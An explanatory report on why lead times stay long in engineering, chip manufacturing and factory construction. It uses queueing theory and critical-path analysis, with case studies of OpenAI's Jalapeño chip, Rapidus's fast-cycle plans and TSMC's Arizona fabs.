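# Irreducible lead times in engineering, manufacturing and clinical development

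## What a lead time consists of

A lead time is the calendar time from the decision to start something until the result is usable. For a car buyer it runs from the order to the delivery, and for a drug company from the choice of a compound to the first prescription. In engineering, manufacturing and clinical development, some lead times stay long even when money and talent are plentiful, and people tend to call these irreducible. The term is imprecise, because nearly every lead time is a mixture of work, waiting in line, and periods when people can only let a process run.

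Processing time is the part of a lead time in which someone or something works on the item. Queue time is the part in which the item waits for a machine, supplier, site or reviewer to become free. The minimum duration of a step is the shortest time it can take by a given method, with no queue and no shortage of money or staff.

### A project of six steps

Suppose a small firm wants to install a new machine on a concrete floor in its yard. The figures are invented, but the structure is typical.

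| Step | Can start after | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design the floor and specify the machine | – | 10 |
| 2. Obtain a building permit | step 1 | 30 |
| 3. Order and receive the machine | step 1 | 50 |
| 4. Dig out and pour the floor | step 2 | 5 |
| 5. Let the concrete harden | step 4 | 25 |
| 6. Install the machine and run it on trial | steps 3 and 5 | 10 |

The durations add up to 130 days, but the project takes only 80 because the machine is on order while the firm gets its permit and lays the floor. The longest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path, sets the length of the project. Here it runs through design, permit, pouring, hardening and installation, which take 10 + 30 + 5 + 25 + 10 = 80 days. The chain through the machine order takes 70 days, so the order has ten days of "float", the time a step can slip before the project finishes late.

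If the supplier halves the delivery time from 50 days to 25, the machine arrives on day 35 instead of day 60, but it sits unused until the floor is ready on day 70. The project still takes 80 days, even though delivery was its longest step. Halving the permit time from 30 days to 15 means the floor is ready on day 55. The critical path then moves to the machine order, because the machine doesn't arrive until day 60. The project ends on day 70, so cutting 15 days from the permit saves only 10 days overall.

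GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns in its guide to project schedules against calling an activity critical merely because it is long or important. Critical activities are hard to identify by eye. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes how a team from the chemical company DuPont tried the critical-path method, then new, on a $10 million chemical plant. DuPont's ordinary schedulers had listed the deliveries they thought critical. The team analysed all 156 design and delivery items by computer and found seven critical ones, three of which the schedulers had missed. Only about a tenth of the jobs in the project were critical.

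A plan like the one in the table is also a little optimistic. Installation needs both the machine and the floor. If each independently has an 80% chance of being ready by day 70, the chance that both are ready by then is only 64%. With ten such inputs, the chance falls to about 11%. GAO advises managers to closely examine any point where many parallel activities merge into one.

### Four kinds of wait

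The 30-day wait for the permit can have several causes. Suppose the law gives neighbours 14 days to object, an official needs one day to read the drawings, and the application sits in a queue for the other 15 days. Hiring a second official could eliminate the queue but would not shorten the objection period. It therefore helps to sort waits by cause, and four causes cover most cases.

- A physical or biological process has to run. Bread dough needs its hours to rise, and a second baker does not shorten them.
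- Evidence accumulates only with time. A householder who has had a roof mended learns whether the repair worked when it next rains hard, and learns whether it lasts after several winters.
- Scarce capacity creates a queue. A dentist may need twenty minutes for a filling and have no free appointment for three weeks.
- Law or custom fixes a procedure. An employee who resigns works out a notice period, even if the successor is already sitting at the next desk.

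The first two kinds are easy to confuse. Dough is not ready until it has risen, but the mended roof may be sound from the first day, and the wait is only to find out whether it is. A better test, such as spraying the roof with a garden hose, can therefore shorten a wait for evidence, and a person willing to accept the risk can act before the evidence is in.

Researchers studying what AI could speed up make similar distinctions. The questionnaire in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) has respondents rate possible limits from insignificant to crucial. It lists the irreducible time of biological and chemical processes separately from empirical validation, shortages of equipment and infrastructure, and the time that institutions and regulators need to adapt.

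### Why busy facilities have queues

Queues can take up most of a lead time, and their size is often surprising. Two results from queueing theory help explain why.

Little's law relates the number of items in a system to the time they spend there:

L = λ × W

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of items in the system, λ (lambda) is the average number that arrive per unit of time, and W is the average time an item spends in the system, including both waiting and service. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) applies the formula to a motorway toll. If 3,600 cars arrive per hour and 20 are at the booths at any moment, the average car spends 20 seconds there. In the paper's chip factory example, 1,000 silicon wafers start each day and about 45,000 are in the building, so managers can calculate, without tracking individual wafers, that a wafer takes 45 days on average to get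 through.

The law is a theorem and needs few assumptions. The system has to be in a steady state, or the observation has to begin and end with the system empty, as with a shop that opens and closes each day. The law holds for any number of servers, whatever order they take the items in. A manager who moves one urgent job to the front, without changing the total number of jobs in the building or the arrival rate, therefore makes other jobs wait longer and leaves the average wait unchanged.

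Little's law doesn't explain why 45,000 wafers should be in the building. Part of the reason is variability. If jobs reached a test bench exactly once an hour and each took exactly one hour, the bench could be busy all day and no job would wait. But if one job takes ninety minutes, every job after it starts half an hour late until the bench has idle time to catch up, and a bench with no idle time never does. Idle time from earlier, when there was no job to run, doesn't help because it can't be stored.

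The mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the size of this effect in 1961:

wait ≈ [u/(1−u)] × [(ca² + cs²)/2] × service time

- The wait is the average time an item spends in the queue before its service begins.
- u is the utilisation, the share of the time in which the server (a machine, a bench, an official) is busy.
- ca is the coefficient of variation of the intervals between arrivals, which means their standard deviation divided by their average. It is 0 for arrivals like clockwork and 1 for arrivals at random.
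- cs is the same measure for the service times.
- The service time is the average time the server spends on one item.

The table gives the average wait at a bench where a job takes one hour on average, both when arrivals and service times are quite irregular (ca = cs = 1) and when they are steadier (ca = cs = 0.5).

| Utilisation | u/(1−u) | Wait, irregular | Wait, steadier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 4 hours | 1 hour |
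| 90% | 9 | 9 hours | 2¼ hours |
| 95% | 19 | 19 hours | 4¾ hours |

When a bench is in use 95% of the time and the work is irregular, a job that needs one hour of bench time takes 20 hours to complete, 19 of them spent waiting. The owner of an expensive bench has good reason to keep it that busy, but doing so makes people wait longer for their results.

Adding capacity or reducing variability shortens the wait. If the bench at 95% utilisation does each job in 54 minutes instead of an hour, its utilisation falls to 85.5% and the average wait drops from 19 hours to a little over five. Pooling machines also helps. *Using Static Capacity Modeling and Queuing Theory Equations to Predict Factory Cycle* (Schelasin, 2011) gives a version of the formula for m identical machines that share one queue, which replaces the first factor with u^(√(2(m+1)) − 1) / (m(1−u)). For one machine, this is again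 u/(1−u). For five machines at 90% utilisation, it is about 1.5, compared with 9 for one machine at the same utilisation.

Reducing variability can be the cheapest way to shorten a queue. Krupka, in *Time as a Primary System Metric*, describes a manufacturing manager who was about to ask for a second, extremely expensive machine because the queue at the first had become unbearable. The queue had formed because the worker who carried parts to the machine was bringing them in large batches to make fewer trips. Changing his schedule saved the factory $1 million.

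Schelasin compared the multi-machine version of the approximation with 17 weeks of results from a chip factory that ran more than fifteen technologies, and found good agreement for the four main product flows in most weeks. The approximation failed when the factory was temporarily short of work, and again for one product when staff intervened to manage its bottlenecks. The test was also lenient, because variability is hard to measure directly and Schelasin inferred it from the factory's own past queue times. The formula is more useful for showing how waits grow than for forecasting them without past queue data.

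### Irreducible relative to a method

Kelley and Walker gave each job a "crash duration", the shortest time in which anyone could do it at any price. In the discussion after their talk, Kelley gave the example of concrete. A builder can use ordinary concrete and wait a relatively long time, or use a quick-setting kind and wait a short time, but there is no option in between. The wait for ordinary concrete is irreducible, yet the builder can shorten the wait by switching to the quick-setting kind, so a claim that a wait is irreducible is incomplete without the method it applies to.

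Limits that look physical may partly reflect ordinary decisions. For the DuPont plant, the company had authorised only a 40-hour week, so the team calculated crash durations by adding workers but not hours. Those durations were therefore not the shortest possible.

There are three ways round a wait, and the firm with the new machine could try each of them.

The first is to run the step faster. The firm might keep the fresh concrete warm, so that it hardens in 20 days instead of 25 and the project takes 75 days. Firms usually try to speed up a step by adding people, but this often helps less than expected. GAO points out that a satellite's test in a vacuum chamber lasts the same number of days however many engineers watch it, and that complex work can take longer with more people because they have to coordinate.

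The second way to shorten the project is to start a step earlier. If the firm applies for its permit on day 5, with outline drawings, and the official accepts them, the project again takes 75 days, although no step has become shorter. The risk is that the final design will differ from the outline and the firm will have to apply again. Planners call such an early start at-risk work, meaning work that begins before the result that would justify it is known and that is wasted if the result is bad.

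The third way is to replace the step with another method, such as using quick-setting concrete. If the concrete hardens in five days, the floor is ready on day 50, but the machine still arrives on day 60, so the project takes 70 days. The new method shortens the step by 20 days but the project by only 10.

### What thinking shortens

In the six-step project, thinking is the main work only in the design step. A designer who needed no time at all would bring the project from 80 days to 70. Computer scientists know this kind of ceiling as Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to work done with AI. If a share p of a task can go N times faster and the rest cannot, the whole goes faster by a factor of

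S = 1 / ((1−p) + p/N)

and however large N becomes, S stays below 1/(1−p). Design is an eighth of the project, so p = 0.125. A designer ten times faster gives S ≈ 1.13, or 71 days, and an infinitely fast one gives 1.14, or 70 days. Almost all of the available gain has gone by the time the designer is ten times faster.

This direct effect is easy to calculate, but in many projects it is probably smaller than the indirect one. The formula assumes that the list of steps is fixed and that the other seven eighths stay the same, but good thinking can change which steps are needed.

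Better analysis can reduce the number of failed rounds in development. Suppose a team develops a part in rounds of designing, making and testing, and each round takes 12 weeks and has a one in three chance of success. On average the team needs three rounds, or 36 weeks. If better analysis beforehand raises the chance of success to two in three, the average falls to one and a half rounds, or 18 weeks, although making and testing the part takes as long as before.

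Better schedules are another indirect gain, though the figures are old. Kelley and Walker report that regular overhauls at DuPont's Louisville works shut units down for 125 hours on average. After the works began to plan overhauls by critical path, the average fell by about a quarter to 93 hours, mainly through better analysis. They expected to reach 78 hours by also speeding up the critical jobs. This is a simple before-and-after comparison by the method's inventors, so some of the gain may have had other causes. Their results for the chemical plant are weaker evidence. The computer found a way to save two months at no cost and two more for an extra 1% of the variable direct cost, but DuPont did not run the project on the team's schedule, and Kelley and Walker conceded that the first two months might reflect padding or error in the original estimate.

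Thinking can also produce new methods, as it did with quick-setting concrete. This is the least predictable of the indirect effects and potentially the largest, since a new method can remove a minimum duration that scheduling cannot shorten. The new method may need its own long trial before anyone relies on it.

Faster thinking can also lengthen some waits. *The Novelty Bottleneck* notes that people may use extra capacity to take on more problems in the same time, rather than finish the same ones sooner. If quicker designers send 5.5% more jobs to a test bench that is already busy 90% of the time, the bench will be busy about 95% of the time, and the average wait in the irregular case above will rise from nine hours to about nineteen.

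## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, from design to deployment

OpenAI designed the Jalapeño chip with the chip company Broadcom for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer users' requests. When the two companies presented the chip in June 2026, OpenAI (2026) claimed that it had gone from initial design to tape-out, the handover of the finished design to the factory, in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own models. OpenAI believes that no other advanced, high-performance custom chip has been developed faster.

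Unlike the steps after tape-out, design is mostly thinking. Design took only an eighth of the time in the six-step project above, but it takes a much larger share of a chip project, so speeding it up should shorten the whole project by more.

### The calendar

*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, is the fullest public account of the dates. The firm's analysts count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out.

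| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team | Shan and colleagues |
| About February 2025 | Initial design starts | Inferred: nine months before tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Shan and colleagues |
| About May 2026 | First chips reach the lab | Inferred: three months of lab work by late August |
| 24 June 2026 | Sample chips run AI models at the planned speed and power | OpenAI |
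| 25 August 2026 | First benchmarks; a revised version is already in the factory | Shan and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | First deployment (planned) | OpenAI |
| 2027, mostly late in the year | Volume production (planned) | Shan and colleagues |

The nine-month and 16-month figures are compatible because both periods end in November 2025 but start at different times. The nine months began in February 2025, which fits the statement in OpenAI's November 2026 post on chip design that its engineers began using a model on Jalapeño in early 2025. The seven months before that presumably went into recruiting people and deciding what to build. The longer figure is the better guide for planning a first chip from nothing. OpenAI uses the nine-month figure more loosely in the highlights at the top of its June announcement, where the chip goes "from design to production in nine months". The body of the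 announcement puts the end of the nine months at tape-out, which comes long before production.

The November date is reasonably firm, with some caveats. Shan and colleagues specify that it was the tape-out of the whole package, including memory and connections, so the processor itself may have gone to the factory somewhat earlier. They also worked closely with OpenAI, which invited them to its labs and supplied the benchmark figures.

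As of November 2026, deployment had probably not begun, or had begun too quietly for anyone to report it. In August, Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected a limited number of systems in 2026 and greater capacity in 2027. On 20 November, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* still gave late 2026 as the expected time for small first deployments. OpenAI's November post describes the design work and does not mention any start of service.

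If OpenAI meets its plan, the project will have taken about 22 months from initial design to first deployment, nine before tape-out and 13 after. If the work before tape-out had taken no time, the project would still have taken 13 months, a speed-up of 1.7 times. Reaching volume production in late 2027 would take about 34 months, 25 of them after tape-out, so eliminating design time would speed that up by less than 1.4 times.

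Physics doesn't account for all of those 13 months. Nvidia's Rubin is a processor of similar size made with the same generation of TSMC's technology. Shan and colleagues date its package tape-out to October 2025, and complete systems were starting to ship to customers about ten months later, in late August 2026. Nvidia has made many such chips before and has mature suppliers and software, while OpenAI was doing all of this for the first time. The physical steps therefore require at most about ten months, and probably less.

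### What the models contributed

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with helping the company's engineers explore more versions of a circuit and with shortening the loops of designing, measuring and checking. It doesn't estimate how long the same team would have needed without AI, so the number of months saved is unknown. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI is accelerating chip design, but they also credit large spending, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team.

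Most of the gains OpenAI has quantified are in the quality of the chip. In its November post, OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by the models cut the area of the basic circuits by about 13% in the unit for parallel calculations and 10% in the unit for matrix arithmetic, and reports that the finished chips confirmed the improvements. In August, Shan and colleagues had reported reductions of 8% and 10%. Smaller circuits leave room for more computing power, but they don't shorten the time a wafer spends in the factory.

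The one figure OpenAI gives for design time comes from work with the chip company AMD. The models helped improve the circuits of a graphics processor by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI equates this to a year of normal progress in under five months, but the comparison depends on what it counts as normal.

The speed is easiest to see in software. OpenAI says that its engineers, working with AI, took two months or less to get three openly released models running at high performance on Jalapeño. The chip's original production plan had not included these models. Shan and colleagues saw throughput at some settings more than double in less than two weeks. A programmer can test a software change in minutes and try again the same day, whereas a change to the circuits requires another round of manufacturing.

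### From tape-out to a usable chip

After tape-out, a mask shop turns the design into masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. An electron beam has to draw each pattern in fine detail, and an advanced chip needs dozens of masks. The factory can start on the lowest layers while the mask shop is still drawing the upper ones, so it only has to wait for the first few masks.

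The factory then builds many copies of the chip on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For a typical layer, one machine lays down a film, another coats it with a light-sensitive material, and a third projects the mask's pattern onto the coating. Further machines wash away part of the coating, etch the film underneath, clean the wafer and measure the result. This sequence repeats dozens of times, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring that connects them, and adds up to many hundreds of steps.

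The order matters because each layer sits on the one below. Even with spare machines, a factory can't start on the wiring until the transistors exist. More machines allow a factory to process more wafers at once, but they finish a single wafer sooner only by reducing the time it spends waiting for a machine.

At the end of the production line, probes touch the contacts of each chip to find the ones that work. The factory then cuts up the wafer and sends the working chips for packaging. Jalapeño's package combines a processor, a separate communication chip and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), 216 gigabytes of HBM4, a new type of stacked memory. The parts sit close together on a common base, an arrangement that TSMC calls CoWoS. Because the parts are made in parallel and come together at packaging, a late delivery of memory holds up finished processors.

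Engineers then begin "bring-up", in which they switch on the first chips, check clocks, memory and connections, and get real programs to run. Qualification then tests whether the chips will last and whether the factory can make them consistently. It usually includes a life test of 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. OpenAI was still working on production qualification in late August, two months after it had shown samples running at full speed.

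| Step | What sets the shortest time | What adds waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Mask making | Speed of the electron beam | Other customers' masks |
| Wafer processing | Rates of film growth, etching and heating, in a fixed order | Queues at hundreds of steps |
| Wafer test | Seconds or minutes per chip | Queues for test machines |
| Packaging | Bonding and curing | Scarce capacity, late parts |
| Bring-up | Time to run programs and trace faults | Unfinished software, too few sample chips |
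| Qualification | Hours of operation under stress | A failed test and its repetition |

Chip factories rarely publish how much of a wafer's time goes to processing and how much to queues. Variability creates a queue at every busy machine, as Kingman's approximation describes, and a wafer passes through hundreds of these queues, so it probably spends more time waiting than being processed. The time an urgent wafer takes is a better guide to the irreducible lead time, and Rapidus's figures below are one example.

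### How long a pass through the factory takes

TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, lets small customers share a wafer, so that several designs split the cost of one set of masks. Europractice, which gives European universities and small firms access to these shared runs, publishes the dates in advance. The table comes from its *TSMC RUN SCHEDULE 2026* (2025). The left column lists technology generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones.

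| Technology | Tape-out | Estimated shipment | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 14 April | 18 June | 65 |
| 65 nm | 10 March | 22 May | 73 |
| 28 nm | 3 February | 26 April | 82 |
| 16 nm | 2 February | 1 May | 88 |
| 7 nm | 7 April | 6 August | 121 |

These are planned durations for typical conditions and orders of fewer than 200 chips, and individual runs may have finished earlier or later. They include mask making, since that happens between tape-out and shipment, but not a package like Jalapeño's. Larger orders can add one to three weeks, the tiny solder bumps that connect a chip to its package add four days, and extra thinning of the wafer adds up to 12 days.

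Wafer fabrication takes longer with each generation, largely because newer chips have more layers and more steps per layer. Jalapeño uses TSMC's 3 nm technology, two generations after 7 nm. About six months passed between its tape-out and the inferred arrival of the first chips in the lab. That is consistent with four months or a little more to make the wafers, followed by packaging and testing.

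The customer's wait starts well before tape-out. For the April run at 7 nm, a customer had to reserve a place by 23 December, 105 days before the run. A signed order was due by 6 February, a trial version of the design file by 11 March and the final file by 5 April. The process takes 226 days from reservation to shipment.

The designers can keep working during those 105 days, but the customer has to commit to a date before knowing whether the design will be ready, which is a mild form of at-risk work. Runs at 16 nm are eight to ten weeks apart in 2026, so a team that misses one by a day waits about two months for the next, and Europractice doesn't allow backup reservations. A team that finishes its design three weeks early still hands it over on the scheduled day, unless it can catch the previous run.

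Companies such as OpenAI order whole wafers and don't depend on shared runs. They have to secure capacity too, on a larger scale.

### The cost of a second pass

Many chip designs go through the factory more than once. If engineers find a fault in the first chips that software can't work around, they correct the design and order a respin, which is another manufacturing run with new masks.

Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens, reports in Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of respondents on chip projects had a design that was right on first silicon (the first chips made from it), down from 14.4% in 2024. The survey, which Siemens runs with Wilson Research Group, covered 604 people. Of these, 320 worked on chips of the same kind as Jalapeño and 284 on reprogrammable chips, which don't need to be manufactured again to correct a fault in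 the logic.

Siemens benefits from a low success rate because it sells software for verification, which means checking before tape-out that a design does what it should. The number of successes is also small, since 5% of 320 people is 16. Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the 2024 and 2026 results are comparable with each other but not directly with earlier results. The 2026 sample had an especially large share of people working on processors and AI chips, which are among the hardest to get right. If the two samples were of similar size, the drop from 14.4% to 5% is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it may reflect a different mix of projects.

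Foster attributes the decline to new kinds of complexity in chips. Logic errors still cause many respins, but respondents also blamed firmware, power, timing and security. He adds that the study doesn't establish the cause. AI tools were entering verification work over the same period, so any help they gave didn't offset the other changes.

Two respins at 121 days each take 242 days, or eight months. Before each respin, engineers also need time to trace the fault, correct the design and check it again. The table uses an invented but plausible figure of 60 days for this work, and compares a three-pass project with three ways of shortening it.

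| Project | Factory time | Including diagnosis | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes of 121 days | 363 | 483 | – |
| Three passes of 50 days | 150 | 270 | 213 |
| Three passes of 15 days | 45 | 165 | 318 |
| One pass of 121 days | 121 | 121 | 362 |

Getting the design right the first time saves more time than either of the faster factories. Even if diagnosis took no time, avoiding both respins would save 242 days, more than the 50-day factory would. A faster factory would save more only if each pass took less than a third of the old time, or about 40 days.

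Better verification takes more time, however, and Siemens found that verification already takes roughly half of project time. If a team delays tape-out by 30 days for more checking, and avoiding a respin saves 181 days, the delay saves time on average when it has at least a one in six chance of preventing a respin. Given that low threshold, it may seem odd that so many chips need respins.

Some faults are very hard to find before the chip exists. Jalapeño's first samples ran at 1.7 billion clock cycles per second. A detailed simulation running at 1,000 cycles per second would need about 20 days to reproduce one second of the chip's operation, so it could not practically catch a fault that appears once an hour. Specialised hardware runs such checks much faster, and engineers can divide them among many computers. Faster or cleverer analysis can also help a great deal, because engineers can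 use it to choose better tests and to prove properties of a circuit without simulating every case.

A respin also often adds less calendar time than the table suggests. If only the wiring is faulty, the factory can use wafers it has set aside with their transistors complete and make just the upper layers. Work on the first chips can also continue while the factory makes the second version.

OpenAI's schedule has this kind of overlap. By 25 August a revised Jalapeño, called B0, was already in the factory while the team was still writing and testing software on the first version. Shan and colleagues describe B0 as an optimisation that delivers about 25% more performance per watt, and they mention no fault that required it. OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts the chip's performance to within 5%, so programmers can test much of their work without a chip. Even so, the project is going through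 the factory twice, despite its exceptionally fast design phase. If B0's wafers started in August and take four months, they will be ready for packaging around December.

### Rapidus and the 50-day promise

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy state support, wants to compete on how fast its factory makes chips. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company told a conference in 2025 it would cut the production time of its 2 nm chips from a typical 120 days to 50. It promised 15 days for hot lots, which are batches of wafers that get priority at every machine.

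The idea is to handle wafers one at a time. In most factories wafers travel in boxes of 25, and some machines, such as furnaces and cleaning baths, treat several boxes at once. A box may have to wait for enough others to fill the furnace. The boxes then arrive at the next machine together and queue there.

Moving wafers in boxes makes them wait, even at machines that process one wafer at a time. Suppose a box of 25 wafers passes through five machines, each of which takes two minutes per wafer. If the whole box must be finished before it moves on, it spends 50 minutes at each machine, or 250 minutes in total. A box of 13 takes 130 minutes. If each wafer could move on as soon as it was ready, all 25 would be finished in 58 minutes.

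Single-wafer processing lowers the output of each machine. If a furnace treats 100 wafers in five hours and a single-wafer machine treats one in ten minutes, the single wafer is ready thirty times sooner. But the furnace turns out 20 wafers an hour and the other machine six, so the factory would need more than three of the new machines to replace one furnace. Smaller boxes also require more trips between machines. Rapidus has not given a figure for the lost output in the material it has presented. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports the company's statement that its chips could cost about ten times as much as Japan's current mainstream parts, but those parts use much older technology, so the comparison shows little about single-wafer processing.

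Faster processing would leave Rapidus with fewer unfinished wafers in its factory. The company plans to start about 25,000 wafers a month once production has expanded. By Little's law, it would have almost 99,000 wafers in process if each took 120 days, and about 41,000 if each took 50. The smaller number would tie up less money, and fewer wafers would be lost if a machine fault went unnoticed.

The evidence for the 50 days is weak. In the slides *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ishimaru (2024), a Rapidus executive, attributes the expected gain to a simulation published in 2000. It predicted that a factory with only single-wafer machines would take 40% less time with boxes of 25 wafers and 60% less with boxes of 13. Taking 60% off 120 days leaves 48, close to the promised 50. If the promise is based on that simulation, it relies on a model of a factory that is more than two decades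 older than the 2 nm process and has far fewer steps.

The 15 days for hot lots are physically more plausible, since a wafer that never queues needs only processing and transport time. If the figure is right, at least 35 of the 50 days in Rapidus's normal flow are spent waiting, and the share is probably even larger in a conventional factory that takes 120 days. But few customers can have this treatment at once, because lots would queue as usual if they all had priority. Each hot lot delays others, and operators may keep a machine idle until it arrives.

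By late 2026 Rapidus had demonstrated much less than a finished chip in 50 days. In July 2025 it measured working 2 nm transistors. The next milestone was a working SRAM cell, a type of memory cell that needs several transistors wired together and appears in almost every processor. Rapidus missed its summer 2026 target for this, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and relayed by Tom's Hardware in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026). By comparison, more than half of TSMC's large SRAM test chips worked in April 2023, over two years before it began volume production of its 2 nm technology.

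The same report describes dust problems in the cleanroom. Rapidus moves wafers on an unusual grid-shaped transport system, which it chose partly to speed up urgent lots, and Tom's Hardware questions whether the company has tested that system enough for contamination. No one has shown a link, and the transport system alone could hardly explain why no memory cells worked.

A fair test would also need a busy factory, because a new plant with few orders has short queues whatever machines it uses. A quick first batch there would prove little about the method. *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Khaleej Times, October 2026) reported that Rapidus had signed up 17 partners to help customers with design and was still looking for manufacturing contracts.

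On 3 December Rapidus postponed some of its more advanced chips to the year ending March 2029 or later but kept others on schedule for the year ending March 2028, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. Customers had asked for more demanding specifications, and Rapidus gave up its plan to meet all of them with a single process design kit, the rules and models engineers need to design chips for a particular factory. Customers for the postponed chips can't finish their designs until they have a suitable kit, and a faster factory wouldn't shorten that wait.

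## TSMC's chip factories in Arizona

Jalapeño needed only about six months from tape-out to the lab because TSMC already had a factory that could make it. When such factories are full, customers have to wait for new ones, which take years to build. TSMC has been building a group of factories in Phoenix, Arizona, since 2021. By late 2026, the first was in full production and builders were about to break ground on the fifth.

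### The dates so far

| | First factory | Second factory | Third factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 4 nm | 3 nm | 2 nm |
| Construction starts | April 2021 | 2022 | April 2025 |
| First machines arrive | December 2022 | Late 2026 | September 2027 (planned) |
| Volume production | Last quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | Before 2030 (planned) |

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and started building it eleven months later, according to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC’s Arizona Expansion*. The company planned to begin production in 2024. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told investors that production would slip to 2025 because Arizona had too few workers skilled in installing equipment in a chip factory. TSMC told investors in January 2026, in remarks copied on the forum SemiWiki, that production had begun in the last quarter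 of 2024. That was about three and a half years after construction started.

Builders took 20 months to get the first factory ready for machines. Installing the machines and transferring the process from Taiwan then took about two years. TSMC plans to do the same work in the second factory in about nine months. If it succeeds, much of the time spent on the first factory was due to missing skills and experience rather than the physical requirements of the machines. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that time was due to the labour shortage and how much to trouble with the process itself, because engineers can only transfer a process to machines that are already running.

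Other companies' chip factories were late for other reasons. TrendForce, a research firm, reports that Samsung's factory in Texas slipped to 2025 because promised subsidies had not arrived, and that Intel's in Ohio slipped from 2025 to the end of 2026.

TSMC first promised production at its second Arizona factory in 2026, then delayed it to 2028. Liu said in January 2024 that the plans depended on customers' demand and on how much the US government would contribute. Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that in January 2026 TSMC brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers had pressed for it. By October the date was the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

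These changes show that the schedule had slack. The second building was complete in January 2026, according to the remarks on SemiWiki. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gave the fourth quarter as the date for moving in the machines. The building may still have needed work on its air and gas systems in between, but it probably also spent some months waiting for equipment.

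### From permit to first wafers

A chip factory needs the usual building permits and special ones for hazardous gases and chemicals. Permits take time because officials must read the applications, which can be voluminous. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* describes local administrators in Malta, New York, working from a makeshift trailer office in 2022 to process the permits for a single GlobalFoundries plant. A company with several projects can do other work while it waits. TSMC was applying for permits for its fourth Arizona factory while it built the third and prepared to equip the second.

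Next comes the building. Chipmaking machines are very sensitive to vibration and dust, so they need a very stable floor and a cleanroom, a hall with constantly filtered air. Builders have to wait for concrete to harden and for specialised trades to become available, and they can't bring in the machines until the hall is clean. The Phoenix site is large enough to employ more than 12,000 construction workers, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026).

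A chipmaker can order its machines while the factory is being built. The most critical ones are for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which projects the finest patterns onto the wafer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, gives a price of $180 million for the standard model. Each machine fills 40 freight containers, and the usual estimate for delivery is 12 to 18 months after the order. A chipmaker that orders when construction starts should therefore have its first machines before the cleanroom is ready.

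Ordering a chip factory's machines early is at-risk work, because billions of dollars of equipment would stand idle if the building was late or demand fell. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* reports that TSMC has applied for tax relief on a possible factory in Texas. Machines and equipment account for $14 billion of the $22.6 billion budget. Construction would start in 2027, but TSMC has budgeted most of the equipment for 2030, a year before the factory would open.

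In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang said the company prepares capacity with its suppliers well in advance and foresees no bottleneck. Smaller buyers may be less confident of their supply. An analyst on the call said ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028, so a chipmaker that wants additional machines from that expansion will have to wait about two years.

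After delivery, technicians connect each machine to power, gases and vacuum pumps and adjust it until it performs like its counterparts elsewhere. Engineers then run test wafers to show that the whole line makes chips to the required standard, a step called process qualification. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* relays a Nikkei report that qualification and the first increase in output can take up to a year, and longer for advanced chips, because engineers have to transfer and check more than 1,000 steps. Small-scale production can begin while machines are still being installed, once a first group can take a wafer through every step.

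### Construction times in different countries

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contains the largest comparison of construction times. It covers about 635 factories on new sites, started in 1990 or later and in production by the end of 2020. They took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to the start of production.

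| Region | Average days |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The average construction time for a chip factory in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s, when Taiwan's average was 642 and China's was 675. TSMC's first Arizona factory took roughly 1,300 days. The more recent Tom's Hardware article *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* puts American construction time at twice Taiwan's, a wider gap than in VerWey's figures.

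VerWey argues that permits are part of the reason. The data are weak evidence for this because the count starts with construction and leaves out time spent getting permits before then. It would include permit delays during construction, but also delays from labour shortages, weak demand and lack of practice. The American average for the 2010s covers only 22 factories, so a few very late projects could have raised it substantially. The regions also built different kinds of factory, and the United States built none of the largest, which start at least 100,000 wafers a month. The sample excludes extensions to existing sites, which is how TSMC often expands.

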